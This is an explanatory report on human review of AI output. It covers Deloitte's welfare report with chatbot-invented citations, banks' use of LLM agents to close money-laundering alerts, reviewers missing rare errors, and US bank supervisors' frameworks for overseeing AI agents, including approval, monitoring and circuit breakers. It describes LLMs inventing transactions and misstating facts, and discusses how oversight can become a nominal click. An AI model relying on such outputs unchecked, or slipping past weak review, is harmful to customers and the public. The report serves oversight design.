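For some of the academic claims, the evidence favours the second possibility. Deloitte replaced the invented Burton Crawford book with chapters she had actually written or edited with others. Janina Boughey, a co-author of two of them, told the *Australian Financial Review* that they did not support one of the report's statements and might support two others only in a general way. She said the statements did not seem to come from reading the work. Burton Crawford agreed, and was not convinced that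 Deloitte had simply cited the wrong publication. A garbled book title would also need only one replacement, but Rudge observed that the corrected report sometimes replaced one false reference with five or more real ones.

The findings about the software, by contrast, rest on code, internal documents and interviews. Legal scholarship could not show whether a program calculates a penalty correctly. Rudge goes further than the evidence when he concludes that AI did the core analysis. The team used the approved tool to support its work on the code, but the published letters do not show how much of the analysis came from it or how carefully people checked the results. An Ombudsman's investigation had separately found that hundreds of payment suspensions were unlawful, so there was good reason to think the system had serious faults.

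Even so, the department had paid for assurance, which is useful only if readers can rely on it without repeating the work. Much of the evidence is in unpublished files, so outsiders can check little except the citations. When a third of those need attention, it is reasonable to trust the unpublished evidence less, just as a bank's credit officer who found three false invoices would doubt the rest of the borrower's accounts. Deloitte concluded that the findings stood after reviewing its own work, and the public documents do not show that the department repeated any of the technical analysis. Rishniw had warned in September that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of the recommendations.

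The report is best judged in parts, because its findings about the software may well be right while its legal and academic arguments need independent support.

### Why a false footnote can be material

The invented quotation is material because of its subject, even though it takes up only one of about 140 footnotes. It concerns how much evidence the government needs before it can claim that a welfare recipient owes it money. The principle sounds sensible, and other legal authorities may support it, but an official who relied on the quotation would have been treating a chatbot's words as a ruling of the Federal Court.

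The people affected were jobseekers who could lose the income they lived on, not Deloitte's clients or the report's readers. The department says on its web page for the report that it has begun to act on the urgent problems Deloitte identified. People Matters' *Australia to restart targeted compliance framework from October 2026* reports that the department plans to bring the compliance system back in stages from 26 October 2026, after pausing parts of it because some payment cancellations were unlawful. A wrong legal standard or a missed defect could therefore recur across many decisions.

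False sources can do harm even when the conclusions they support are correct. Deloitte's report criticised the system, so anyone who wanted to keep the system unchanged could point to the invented book as a reason to ignore the criticism. The mistake in the footnotes would then harm jobseekers, whom the report was meant to protect.

Under a review plan based on materiality, the attention a source gets would therefore depend on what it supports, regardless of how much of the page it takes up. A reviewer would open every source behind a statement of law or a recommendation and find the exact passage, and would read any quotation from a judge in the original before the report goes out. References for background facts, such as published unemployment statistics, are less urgent, and she could check only a sample of them.

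Checking the references would have cost little compared with the refund. If a junior consultant's time costs A$200 an hour, seven hours spent looking up every reference would cost A$1,400, or 0.3% of the fee. That is worth paying if it lowers the chance of a A$97,587 refund by about 1.4 percentage points, even without counting damage to the firm's reputation or to the people the report affects. The partner responsible for the report has left Deloitte or is leaving, and the firm has faced a similar controversy over a report for a Canadian provincial government.

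## Reviewing AI conclusions on money-laundering alerts

A reviewer who looked up ten of the references in Deloitte's report would probably have found one that could not be traced. Errors can be far rarer when banks use AI to sort money-laundering alerts. A reviewer may read hundreds of correct conclusions before she reaches a wrong one, and by then she may no longer be checking carefully.

### How a bank handles an alert

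Banks use software to monitor customers' transactions for signs of money laundering. Most of this software applies fixed rules, such as a limit on payments to new recipients within a few days. When a customer breaks a rule, the software raises an alert and an analyst looks for an innocent explanation.

Suppose a student receives £500 from each of six people in one day and sends £3,000 abroad that evening. He may be a money mule, whose account criminals use to move stolen money, or he may be collecting rent from his housemates for a landlord in Spain. An analyst reviewing the alert checks his identity documents, account history and logins, the people who paid him, and any previous alerts. She closes the alert or escalates it for deeper investigation, and records why. Some cases end in a suspicious activity report (SAR), which goes to the National Crime Agency in Britain and to the Financial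 Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in the United States. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) notes that investigating alerts and documenting the reasons for decisions account for most of the cost.

The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by the research firm Datos Insights that 90% to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. The rate varies between systems. *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that analysts at the Singaporean bank OCBC confirmed 61% of the alerts from a set of rules aimed at likely criminals.

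### Where generative AI comes in

Generative AI can gather the evidence on an alert, recommend whether to close it, and draft the suspicious activity report (SAR). The draft is valuable because a SAR needs a narrative explaining who did what, when, where and how. American banks normally have 30 days to file a SAR after detecting the activity. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) cites FinCEN's estimate that the final stages of preparing a SAR take between 25 minutes and more than five hours.

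Naik and colleagues first had general-purpose LLMs such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 write drafts from raw case data. The drafts were reasonable in simple cases. In complicated cases, the models invented transactions and interactions even when instructed not to add anything, and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved.

Their own system, Co-Investigator AI, divides the work among several AI agents:

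1. A privacy filter masks personal details, and predictive models suggest which crimes the case resembles.
2. A planning agent chooses specialist agents to examine, for example, the speed of payments, links to high-risk countries or the customer's messages. Another agent searches news reports and sanctions lists.
3. A writing agent turns the findings into a draft.
4. A checking agent compares the draft's names, dates and amounts with the case data, and its description of the risks with the specialist agents' findings.
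5. A human investigator edits the result.

The checking agent is likely to catch an invented payment but less likely to catch an omission. If no specialist agent detected that the student's six "housemates" live in different cities, that fact will be missing from both the draft and the findings used to check it.

The published evaluation is weak evidence that the system saves time. Six experienced investigators from a financial technology company rated its drafts from 1 to 5. Naik and colleagues say it saves investigators around 61% of their time, but they got this figure by converting an average efficiency rating of 3.06 out of 5 to a percentage. By the same conversion, the lowest possible rating would count as a 20% saving. They do not report timing the work, or how often errors in the drafts were detected.

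In OCBC's system, a predictive model scores customers, and an LLM turns the ten factors that most affected each score into a short narrative for the analyst. In a month of live use, three analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts, up from 61% under the old rules, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. By these figures, confirmed cases roughly doubled, from 129 to 269.

Some of that improvement may come from analysts relying on the narratives. When Zhang and colleagues tested three LLMs, each sometimes misreported how much a factor had contributed, occasionally by ten times. They also warn that narratives may influence analysts' judgement. Analysts had the narratives when they confirmed the alerts counted in the 89%, so a persuasive narrative could raise that figure by leading them to confirm alerts about innocent customers. OCBC could test this by having other analysts judge a sample of the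 same alerts without the narratives.

FIS, an American banking software company, has a product that links each statement to its source and requires an analyst to confirm every alert closure. Starling Bank, a British online bank, has an agent that investigates an alert and reaches a decision within 17 seconds, but The Paypers reports that the extent of human review is not public. In PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, the co-founder of another supplier describes agents that close low-risk alerts by themselves. He says that for alerts that still go to an analyst, AI can cut the average investigation from about five minutes to about one.

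The consultancy McKinsey claims that AI also improves quality. It found AI-written reports more complete than analysts' when measured against checklists, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. A reviewer can use a checklist to confirm that a report explains where the student's £3,000 came from, but not that the explanation is true.

Lee (2025), in *Retrofitting AI Into Model Risk Management Is Key to Reg AI Adoption*, argues that the risk is manageable because an analyst remains accountable for every alert and can check the AI's citations. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but whether it catches errors depends on how many there are and how well analysts find them.

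### One wrong closure in 883

Suppose a bank's software raises 10,000 alerts in a month, and 200 of them are truly suspicious. An AI system escalates 95% of the suspicious alerts and wrongly escalates 10% of the others.

| | Truly suspicious | Not suspicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends escalating | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| AI recommends closing | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

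Of the 8,830 alerts that the AI recommends closing, 10 are suspicious, or one in 883. The other 99.9% are correct.

If a reviewer reads every closure and catches 30% of the errors, she finds three of the ten suspicious alerts that were wrongly closed. At one minute per closure, this takes 147 hours, or 49 hours for each error she finds. At five minutes, it takes 736 hours. She'll also reopen some correct closures, and even a 1% rate would send 88 innocent alerts for a second look along with the three suspicious ones. The other seven suspicious alerts stay closed, and the bank's records show that a person approved them.

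Reviewing a 5% random sample of each month's closures takes only about 37 hours at five minutes an alert, but it rarely finds an error. The sample contains about 442 closures and, on average, half an error, with a 60% chance of containing none. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors in the sample would find at least one in only about one month in seven.

A clean sample is therefore poor evidence that the AI is working well. If the AI became three times worse and wrongly closed 30 suspicious alerts, the sample would still have a 64% chance of being clean. Sampling is better at detecting a sudden, large failure. If a faulty update made the AI close half of the suspicious alerts, the same monthly sample would have a 78% chance of revealing at least one error.

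The bank might do better to spend some of the reviewer's time on the 1,170 escalated alerts. About one in six of these is suspicious. If overworked analysts wrongly dismiss 10% of the suspicious ones, the bank misses 19 cases, nearly twice as many as the AI wrongly closes.

Reviewing closures also can't find suspicious customers who never triggered an alert. In OCBC's tests on past cases, about one in five true money mules scored too low to trigger one. If the invented bank's software missed the same share, the bank would have another 50 suspicious cases that no analyst or AI had looked at, five times as many as the AI wrongly closed.

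### Why people miss rare targets

People often miss things that are rarely there, which may help explain why someone whose whole job is to find mistakes would detect only 30% of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using an artificial baggage-screening task in which people looked for tools among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

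The effect also appears in professional work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

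Even a 1% rate is about nine times the error rate among the invented bank's closures. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) examined rarer targets in a baggage-screening game. Players found only 27% of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The 27% is close to the reviewer's invented 30%, but the comparison is loose because the 0.15% describes how rare each type of item was, and players also had many other, more common items to find.

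Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. They used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the bank's reviewer, H is the share of wrong closures she catches and F is the share of correct closures she reopens by mistake. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well she can tell wrong closures from correct ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence she wants before reopening an alert. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity greatly raises the criterion but has no consistent effect on sensitivity.

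Suppose the reviewer's sensitivity is 2. With a neutral criterion of 0, she catches 84% of the wrong closures but reopens 16% of the correct ones. At the invented bank, she finds about 8 errors and reopens 1,400 innocent alerts. If her criterion rises to about 1.5 while her ability to recognise a suspicious file stays the same, she catches only 30% of the wrong closures but reopens only about 50 innocent alerts.

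To find the five extra errors, she would have to reopen about 1,350 more innocent alerts, or 250 for each error. Her reluctance to reopen alerts is therefore reasonable in most cases, and Evans and colleagues make a similar point about rare events in general. But it is a mistake when missing a crime would do more harm to the bank or the public than reopening 250 innocent alerts. This is a good reason to tell reviewers which closures have high materiality, because they can't work out from a general instruction to be vigilant where to lower their criterion.

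Inattention may also cause misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and concluded that most misses happened because their attention had drifted. If so, a second reviewer could help, because two people's attention will not always drift at the same time. *Errors in visual search* suggests that the benefit depends on the target, because people miss clearly visible targets almost at random but tend to miss the same hard-to-see ones repeatedly.

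The effect is difficult to remove. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one, adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection, and that it also increased false alarms. Banks can plant known errors among real closures to test their reviewers, but they shouldn't assume this will also make them more accurate.

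### How far this applies to case files

The direction of these results probably carries over to alert review more reliably than their size. A reviewer of AI closures also makes the same yes-or-no judgement hundreds of times, and the answer is nearly always no. Expertise may not protect her, since Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices.

The effect could be smaller in a bank for several reasons. It was larger in laboratory studies that told people after every image whether they were right, and a bank's reviewer seldom gets such feedback. Small studies also reported larger effects than big ones, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. Few of the studies tested targets as rare as one in 883. The reviewer can also open another document or ask the customer a question, unlike someone looking at an X-ray of a suitcase.

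Older research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare signal, is an even looser comparison. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in those experiments watched for brief signals, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A case file also stays in view, so the reviewer has time to find the problem if her workload allows it.

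The effect could also be larger in a bank, because the ten wrong closures are the suspicious alerts that looked innocent to the AI, rather than a random sample, and each may come with a fluent explanation. A reviewer would find it hard to doubt "Six equal payments followed by one transfer to a landlord, consistent with shared rent" without checking where the six people live. In most search experiments, participants don't see a misleading explanation of the item they are judging.

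No published controlled study appears to have tested how well financial-crime analysts review conclusions from generative AI. The closest research uses predictive AI. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes an experiment in which real fraud analysts accepted or declined online card payments using a model's risk score and different explanations. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) reports interviews with analysts from a related experiment. One said they double-checked the explanations but would get faster if they came to trust them. Another found the experiment much less stressful than real work because there were fewer transactions to review.

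In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), people who handle cybersecurity alerts ranked over-reliance on LLMs as a greater concern than invented content. The paper proposes comparing senior and junior analysts with and without an LLM, under time pressure. A bank could run the same experiment on old money-laundering alerts whose outcome it already knows.

Until someone does, it seems sensible to make each closure easier to dispute. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes that the AI list supporting evidence separately from evidence that is missing or contradicts its conclusion. In the student's case, the AI could list "No record that the payers share his address", which the reviewer could then check. The paper also tests whether changing a relevant fact changes the recommendation. If the AI would still close the alert after someone replaced the landlord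 with a cryptocurrency exchange, it probably didn't base its recommendation on the rent explanation.

### Which closures need the most review

A reviewer who cannot read all 8,830 closures carefully should start with those where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose the riskiest tenth, 883 alerts, contains six of the ten errors. Spending ten minutes on each takes 147 hours, the same time as spending one minute on every closure. If the longer check catches 60% of the errors, she finds three or four, which is only slightly more than before, but these are the errors most likely to matter.

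Possible sanctions exposure is a strong reason for careful review. A bank may break the law as soon as it processes a payment for a sanctioned person, and it may be unable to get the money back. In October 2026 Bank of America agreed to pay $11.6 million over 475 apparent sanctions violations, as Khaama Press' *Bank of America Faces $1.21 Billion in US Penalties Over Suspicious Transactions* reports. The causes of the apparent violations included software faults, poorly calibrated screening and human error.

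The customer's risk affects both the chance that an alert is wrongly closed and the likely harm if it is. A transfer by a company that has unknown owners and receives payments from strangers deserves more attention than the same transfer by a long-established bakery. But a bank's risk ratings can be wrong, so the reviewer should still sample some closures for customers rated low-risk.

The amount is a less reliable guide to how much review an alert needs, because criminals can divide a large sum into deposits below reporting thresholds. Twenty closed alerts of £4,000 each may deserve more review than one of £50,000 if the same person controls all twenty accounts. Even a single small payment can be serious if it may finance terrorism.

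A wrong closure also matters more if the bank is unlikely to discover it later. OCBC's analysts can spend a few weeks observing an account with suspicious behaviour but low transaction values, and many such accounts later show harmful activity. Closing an alert is riskier when the customer is about to leave the bank, because there may be no further transactions to reveal the mistake.

The larger Bank of America case shows that banks can find old omissions, but that finding them late is a poor substitute for review. The case concerned the settings of the bank's monitoring software, not generative AI. FinCEN fined the bank $1.2 billion for failures that included reporting more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions late. After the bank changed its settings, it identified nearly 8,900 reports it had missed, covering about $4 billion, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2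 billion for systemic violations* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) notes that the Treasury considered the late reports of limited use to law enforcement.

Bank of America's own tests had repeatedly found suspicious activity below its alert thresholds. The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) says that for most of the period the bank had no objective limit on how many suspicious cases it would accept missing, and that it presented a 2021 adjustment as a way to reduce its caseload. The bank expected the eventual correction to require about 750 more staff. A bank that uses AI to close alerts faces the same temptation to judge the system by the work it saves. Before deployment, it could set a limit on wrong closures, with a lower one for sanctions cases. In June 2026 CNA reported that American examiners were asking banks about human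 oversight of AI in areas such as sanctions screening, although US agencies have withdrawn their specific guidance on anti-money-laundering models.

A wrong closure can also make later errors more likely. If an analyst accepts that the student's first £3,000 was rent, the next analyst will find that explanation in the file when the student receives another £3,000. OCBC also uses analysts' confirmed decisions to retrain its predictive model, so a mistaken decision could train the model to treat similar accounts as innocent. A bank that retrains its model this way should exclude closures that nobody checked independently.

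## United States bank supervision: model materiality and the 2026 framework for generative AI

In the United States, the guidance that covers a bank's anti-money-laundering tool depends on how the tool works. Guidance that federal supervisors revised in April 2026 covers a predictive model that scores customers, but not an LLM that writes the reasons for closing an alert. The nearest equivalent for the LLM is a framework that one of those supervisors wrote for its own examiners and published in November. Both documents link stronger controls to higher stakes, but neither specifies how closely a bank should check a particular decision.

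### Exposure, purpose and materiality

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). On 17 April 2026 they jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), known as SR 26-2. It replaces SR 11-7, the main guidance since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law.

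The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The definition covers a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but not a fixed rule with no such theory behind it. Some of the software that raises money-laundering alerts therefore falls outside the guidance.

A bank judges how risky a model is by assessing its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk is roughly how easily the model could be wrong, and it depends on the model's assumptions, complexity and data quality. Materiality is how much an error would matter, and it depends on the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is the significance of the model's output to the bank's business decisions, which the bank can quantify, for example by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is what the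 model is for, which the bank assesses qualitatively.

Suppose a bank has $2 billion of car loans to 100,000 borrowers. One model predicts who will reply to an offer of cheaper insurance. Another estimates how much the bank will lose on defaults, so that it can set money aside. Both models have the same exposure when measured by portfolio size. If the insurance model overestimates the reply rate by one percentage point, the bank gets 1,000 fewer replies than expected. If the default model underestimates losses by 1% of the balance, the bank sets aside $20 million too little and overstates its profit. The agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks, so the default model is more material.

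But portfolio size is a crude measure of exposure. A bank that measured exposure by the likely cost of an error would have distinguished these two models without considering their purpose. Purpose matters most when the harm has little to do with the amount of money involved. For example, a statistical model used to detect sanctions evasion might cover only $5 million of payments a year, but the bank could break the law if the model missed a single prohibited payment.

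If a bank scored that model 1 out of 5 for exposure and 5 for purpose, then averaged the scores, it would get a 3 and might treat the model as fairly ordinary. Taking the higher score fits the guidance better, because the agencies call for more rigorous oversight when either exposure or purpose makes a model highly material.

A bank may only need to list a model it considers immaterial, monitor its performance and notice if it becomes more important. A highly material model warrants more thorough testing, validation and monitoring. Banks normally validate a model, assessing whether it performs as expected, before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank can limit how staff use the model or monitor it more closely until it is validated. Even an accurate model can be risky if a bank misapplies it. For example, a model built on data from salaried borrowers may predict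 their defaults well but be unreliable for farmers.

### Aggregate risk and effective challenge

The agencies also consider it sound practice to assess models together, because several can fail for the same reason. Suppose a bank's models for approving mortgages, valuing collateral and estimating losses each need a house-price forecast, and any forecast has a 5% chance of being badly wrong in a given year. If all three models use the same forecast, they will all rely on a bad one about once in 20 years, compared with about once in 8,000 years if they use three independent forecasts. A bank that rated each model separately would miss this shared risk.

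Effective challenge is the part of the guidance closest to human review, and it requires a combination of expertise, independence and standing. A trainee who is independent of the lending team may know too little to question its model, and the person who built the model isn't independent.

The agencies apply effective challenge to models, from development to monitoring, rather than to individual outputs. A validator who checks whether a model that predicts loan defaults works for farmers can find a weakness that affects thousands of loans, but she will not notice that somebody typed one farm's income incorrectly. A bank therefore also needs a loan officer to check whether the model is right about a particular farm.

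### Why the agencies left out generative AI

None of this formally applies to generative AI or AI agents. The agencies excluded both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose suitable controls under their existing governance practices.

A better argument for the exclusion than novelty is that much of the guidance assumes a model produces a number. Outcomes analysis, for instance, compares a model's outputs with what later happened. A bank can do this with a predicted default rate, but not with a credit memo made up of many separate claims. A supplier may also change an LLM after the bank has validated it. A bank that applied the old methods without adapting them could spend months on validation and learn little about the tool its staff use.

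One objection to the exclusion is that it left a gap just as banks were adopting these tools. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to resolve many concerns about AI agents themselves. It also cites a 978% rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but this shows little about banks, and the period began before ChatGPT existed. Another American Banker piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still face the risks, which is consistent with the agencies' own footnote on the exclusion.

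The objection is strongest where an excluded tool does the same job as an included one. Suppose a bank replaces its model for predicting loan defaults with an LLM that reads a borrower's accounts and estimates the chance of default. The LLM has the same exposure and purpose as the old model, but the guidance does not cover it.

The OCC's earlier handbook on model risk dealt with this better. IBM's *The evolution of OCC expectations for model risk management* explains that under the handbook, controls depended on how extensive and complex a method was, whether or not it counted as a model. In IBM's example, a simple algorithm that sorts customers into groups may not qualify as a model, but it can create substantial risk if a bank uses it to rate customers. The OCC withdrew the handbook's model risk booklet in April, along with its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to the agency's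 *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank may need it if it relies heavily on complex models. They also promise not to criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to illegal or unsafe conduct. Under the OCC's rules, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, this is the general policy for supervisory guidance, although examiners may cite guidance as an example of good practice.

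In April the agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) and Orrick (2026) both described the request as still planned in May, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by late November. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had asked whether the Fed's AI guidance was "fit for the future". She expected other risk-management practices to support banks' adoption of generative AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

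### The Comptroller's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. The title is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and the accompanying framework covers ordinary chatbots and agents as well as anything more advanced. It focuses mainly on generative AI and agents because the April guidance still applies to predictive models.

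The OCC (2026) addresses its framework to examiners, the officials who inspect banks. The agency discloses that AI helped prepare the document and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it, but does not say how closely that person checked it.

The OCC divides the subject into 16 components under six pillars. For an agent that closes money-laundering alerts, they would work roughly as follows:

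- Purpose sets out which alerts the agent may close.
- Risk covers what could happen if it closes a suspicious one.
- Control includes the safeguards against wrong or unauthorised closures.
- Oversight identifies who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it.
- Resilience covers how the bank would stop the agent and repair the damage.
- Assurance provides evidence that the safeguards still work.

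The pillar on purpose makes it possible to find a problem without knowing whether the AI's answer was right. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that an examiner may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. If a bank permits its agent to close alerts only for low-risk customers, it can search the logs for alerts the agent closed for other customers without first establishing whether any of them were laundering money.

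### A simple agent that can lose money quickly

The OCC's main principle is that controls could strengthen as the possible consequences of failure or misuse increase, and that these consequences matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

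Suppose a payment agent's only rule is to pay any invoice under $10,000 that has a valid order number. A fraudster obtains a list of order numbers and submits 300 invoices for $9,000 each on a Friday night. By Monday the bank has paid him $2.7 million, and it may recover very little. An LLM that drafts internal reports is far more complex and probably makes more mistakes, but a mistake does no harm until somebody relies on the draft, so the bank has a chance to catch each one.

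The April guidance would cover neither tool, because the payment agent applies a fixed rule and the drafting tool is generative AI. A bank that looked only at its list of models could therefore miss the riskier tool.

The comparison also depends on the drafts staying internal and on someone checking them. Deloitte's team used a chatbot for what it regarded as formatting, and invented sources reached a government department. Mayer Brown points out that the OCC anticipates this kind of change. A tool that a bank approved for internal research may need another review before it affects customers or decisions.

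Examiners can also consider whether the bank can reverse an action, and whether an agent acts by itself or waits for approval. Sensitive data creates a separate risk, because an assistant that reads customers' bank statements can leak them even if all its answers are correct. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including the effect on customers, how well the bank can explain an output, what the system has permission to do, and how it depends on other systems. Singapore's guidelines have a shorter list, with three dimensions.

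Including the effect on customers improves on the April guidance, which defines model risk by adverse financial consequences. If a model's error leads a bank to refuse someone a mortgage, the bank may lose almost nothing, but the error changes where that person can live.

### The four tiers

The OCC uses these factors to sort AI applications into four illustrative tiers. The table is based on the summary in *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), an article by another law firm, Crowell & Moring.

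| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | The AI acts with some or full autonomy; errors have large effects and are hard or impossible to reverse | Making payments; deciding on credit in real time; releasing payments held for suspected fraud |
| 2. High | The AI acts directly or strongly influences a decision while a person monitors it | Helping to underwrite loans; contacting customers; handling money-laundering alerts |
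| 3. Moderate | The AI supports a decision that a person must approve; errors are reversible and the data are not very sensitive | Summarising documents for credit memos; helping with research |
| 4. Low | The AI takes no action, sees no customer or financial data, and stays under full human control | Answering general staff questions; helping to write code |

The tiers apply to use cases, so a tool can change tier when it is used for something else. Help with writing code is normally in Tier 4, but code that changes access to internal data is in Tier 2.

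An American bank using the same LLM would find the £4 million credit memo hard to classify. Summarising the manufacturer's accounts would seem to belong in Tier 3, but recommending the loan is closer to the underwriting example in Tier 2. The bank could put the summary and the recommendation in different tiers, or put the whole memo in Tier 2. Using Tier 2 for both is safer if the analyst reads them together, because a summary that supports a recommendation can influence her as much as the recommendation does.

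Classifying the tool still doesn't determine how much review each memo needs. The same LLM may write memos about a $50,000 loan and a $5 million loan. Both memos get the same tier because they belong to the same use case, although an error in the second could cost 100 times as much. A bank therefore has to add its own measure of how material each decision is.

A bank also has to decide what each tier means in practice. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC does not require a scoring formula or assign fixed controls to the tiers. This lets a bank choose controls that suit its tools, but two banks could both put alert handling in Tier 2 and give it very different amounts of review.

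The framework is weaker on aggregate risk than the April guidance. The OCC says it does not require banks to add up their AI risks, on the grounds that these belong in existing categories such as credit and compliance risk. But a bank may use one LLM to draft fee letters, summarise borrowers' accounts and explain why it closed an alert. If an update makes the model worse at reading tables, it will do all three jobs worse at once. Examiners can still ask about this, because dependence on other systems is one of the OCC's risk factors. A bank would be sensible to keep a list of every tool that relies on each model.

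The OCC does address one way small errors accumulate. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that after an AI error, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that it has put things right. If 20,000 letters each misstated a fee by £3, this would mean finding all 20,000 customers, not just correcting the letter that somebody complained about.

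### What counts as human oversight

The OCC lets a bank take human oversight into account when it assigns a tier to an AI application, so adding a human reviewer can make the application look less risky. This is reasonable if the reviewer catches errors. Otherwise the bank may count the same safeguard twice, by putting the tool in a lower tier because somebody approves every output and then using the lower tier to justify a quick approval.

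Suppose two banks each have 1,000 memos containing 20 serious errors. Reviewers at one bank catch 80% of the errors and miss four, while reviewers at the other catch 30% and miss 14. Both banks' policies require human approval, so both tools could go in Tier 3. A bank could avoid this problem by first classifying the tool as if nobody checked its output, then using that tier to decide how much review it needs. It could lower the tier only after testing its reviewers on planted errors.

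The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each output before the bank uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. Morrison Foerster reports that the choice may depend on the consequences, the AI's autonomy, whether errors are reversible, and the volume of work.

The OCC also recognises that approval can be an empty formality. Crowell & Moring quote its concern about reducing a reviewer's role to "a nominal click". According to Greenberg Traurig, a reviewer may need expertise, information, authority, and enough capacity to do the job. The list overlaps with effective challenge, which also requires expertise and the standing to change the outcome, but it omits independence, although the OCC covers independent challenge elsewhere in the framework. Independence matters here too, because even a competent analyst with plenty of time can lose it by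 reading the memo before forming her own view.

Capacity is the easiest of these conditions to check with numbers. The invented bank in the money-laundering example had 8,830 AI closures to review each month. Two full-time reviewers working 150 hours each would have about two minutes per closure. If a proper check takes five minutes, the bank needs five reviewers. It could instead check fewer closures carefully, but it should not record two-minute approvals as proper checks. The OCC warns that approving large volumes can undermine oversight, and too little time per closure is one reason.

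Monitoring has a similar problem with fast systems. If an agent makes 20 payments a minute and the person monitoring it needs two minutes to understand a warning, 40 more payments will go out before she can stop it. Greenberg Traurig's summary includes automatic controls that can help, such as limits on an agent's speed and circuit breakers that halt it when something unusual happens. A rule that stopped the invoice agent after it had paid $100,000 in one night, until a person restarted it, would have cut the bank's loss from $2.7 million to about $100,000, even if nobody had looked at an invoice before Monday. For fast payments, such a limit is probably a better first defence than human review.

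It would help much less with alerts, because a wrong closure looks the same as a correct one. The OCC suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For alerts, this could mean reviewing closures in high-risk groups separately, so that thousands of easy cases don't hide the few that matter.

### What examiners can ask and require

Banks do not have to follow the framework. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect them to use it to assess themselves. Examiners are to adjust their work to the materiality of each use case and the bank's size and complexity. Unlike the April guidance, the framework is not aimed mainly at banks above $30 billion, so examiners may also ask community banks about it.

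Some examiners were asking about AI, for example in sanctions screening, before the framework appeared, as CNA reported in June. Crowell & Moring cite an October Reuters report that all three federal agencies were asking banks about their AI controls. Banks supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC may therefore face similar questions, although Mayer Brown describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI. State supervisors had released their own framework in September.

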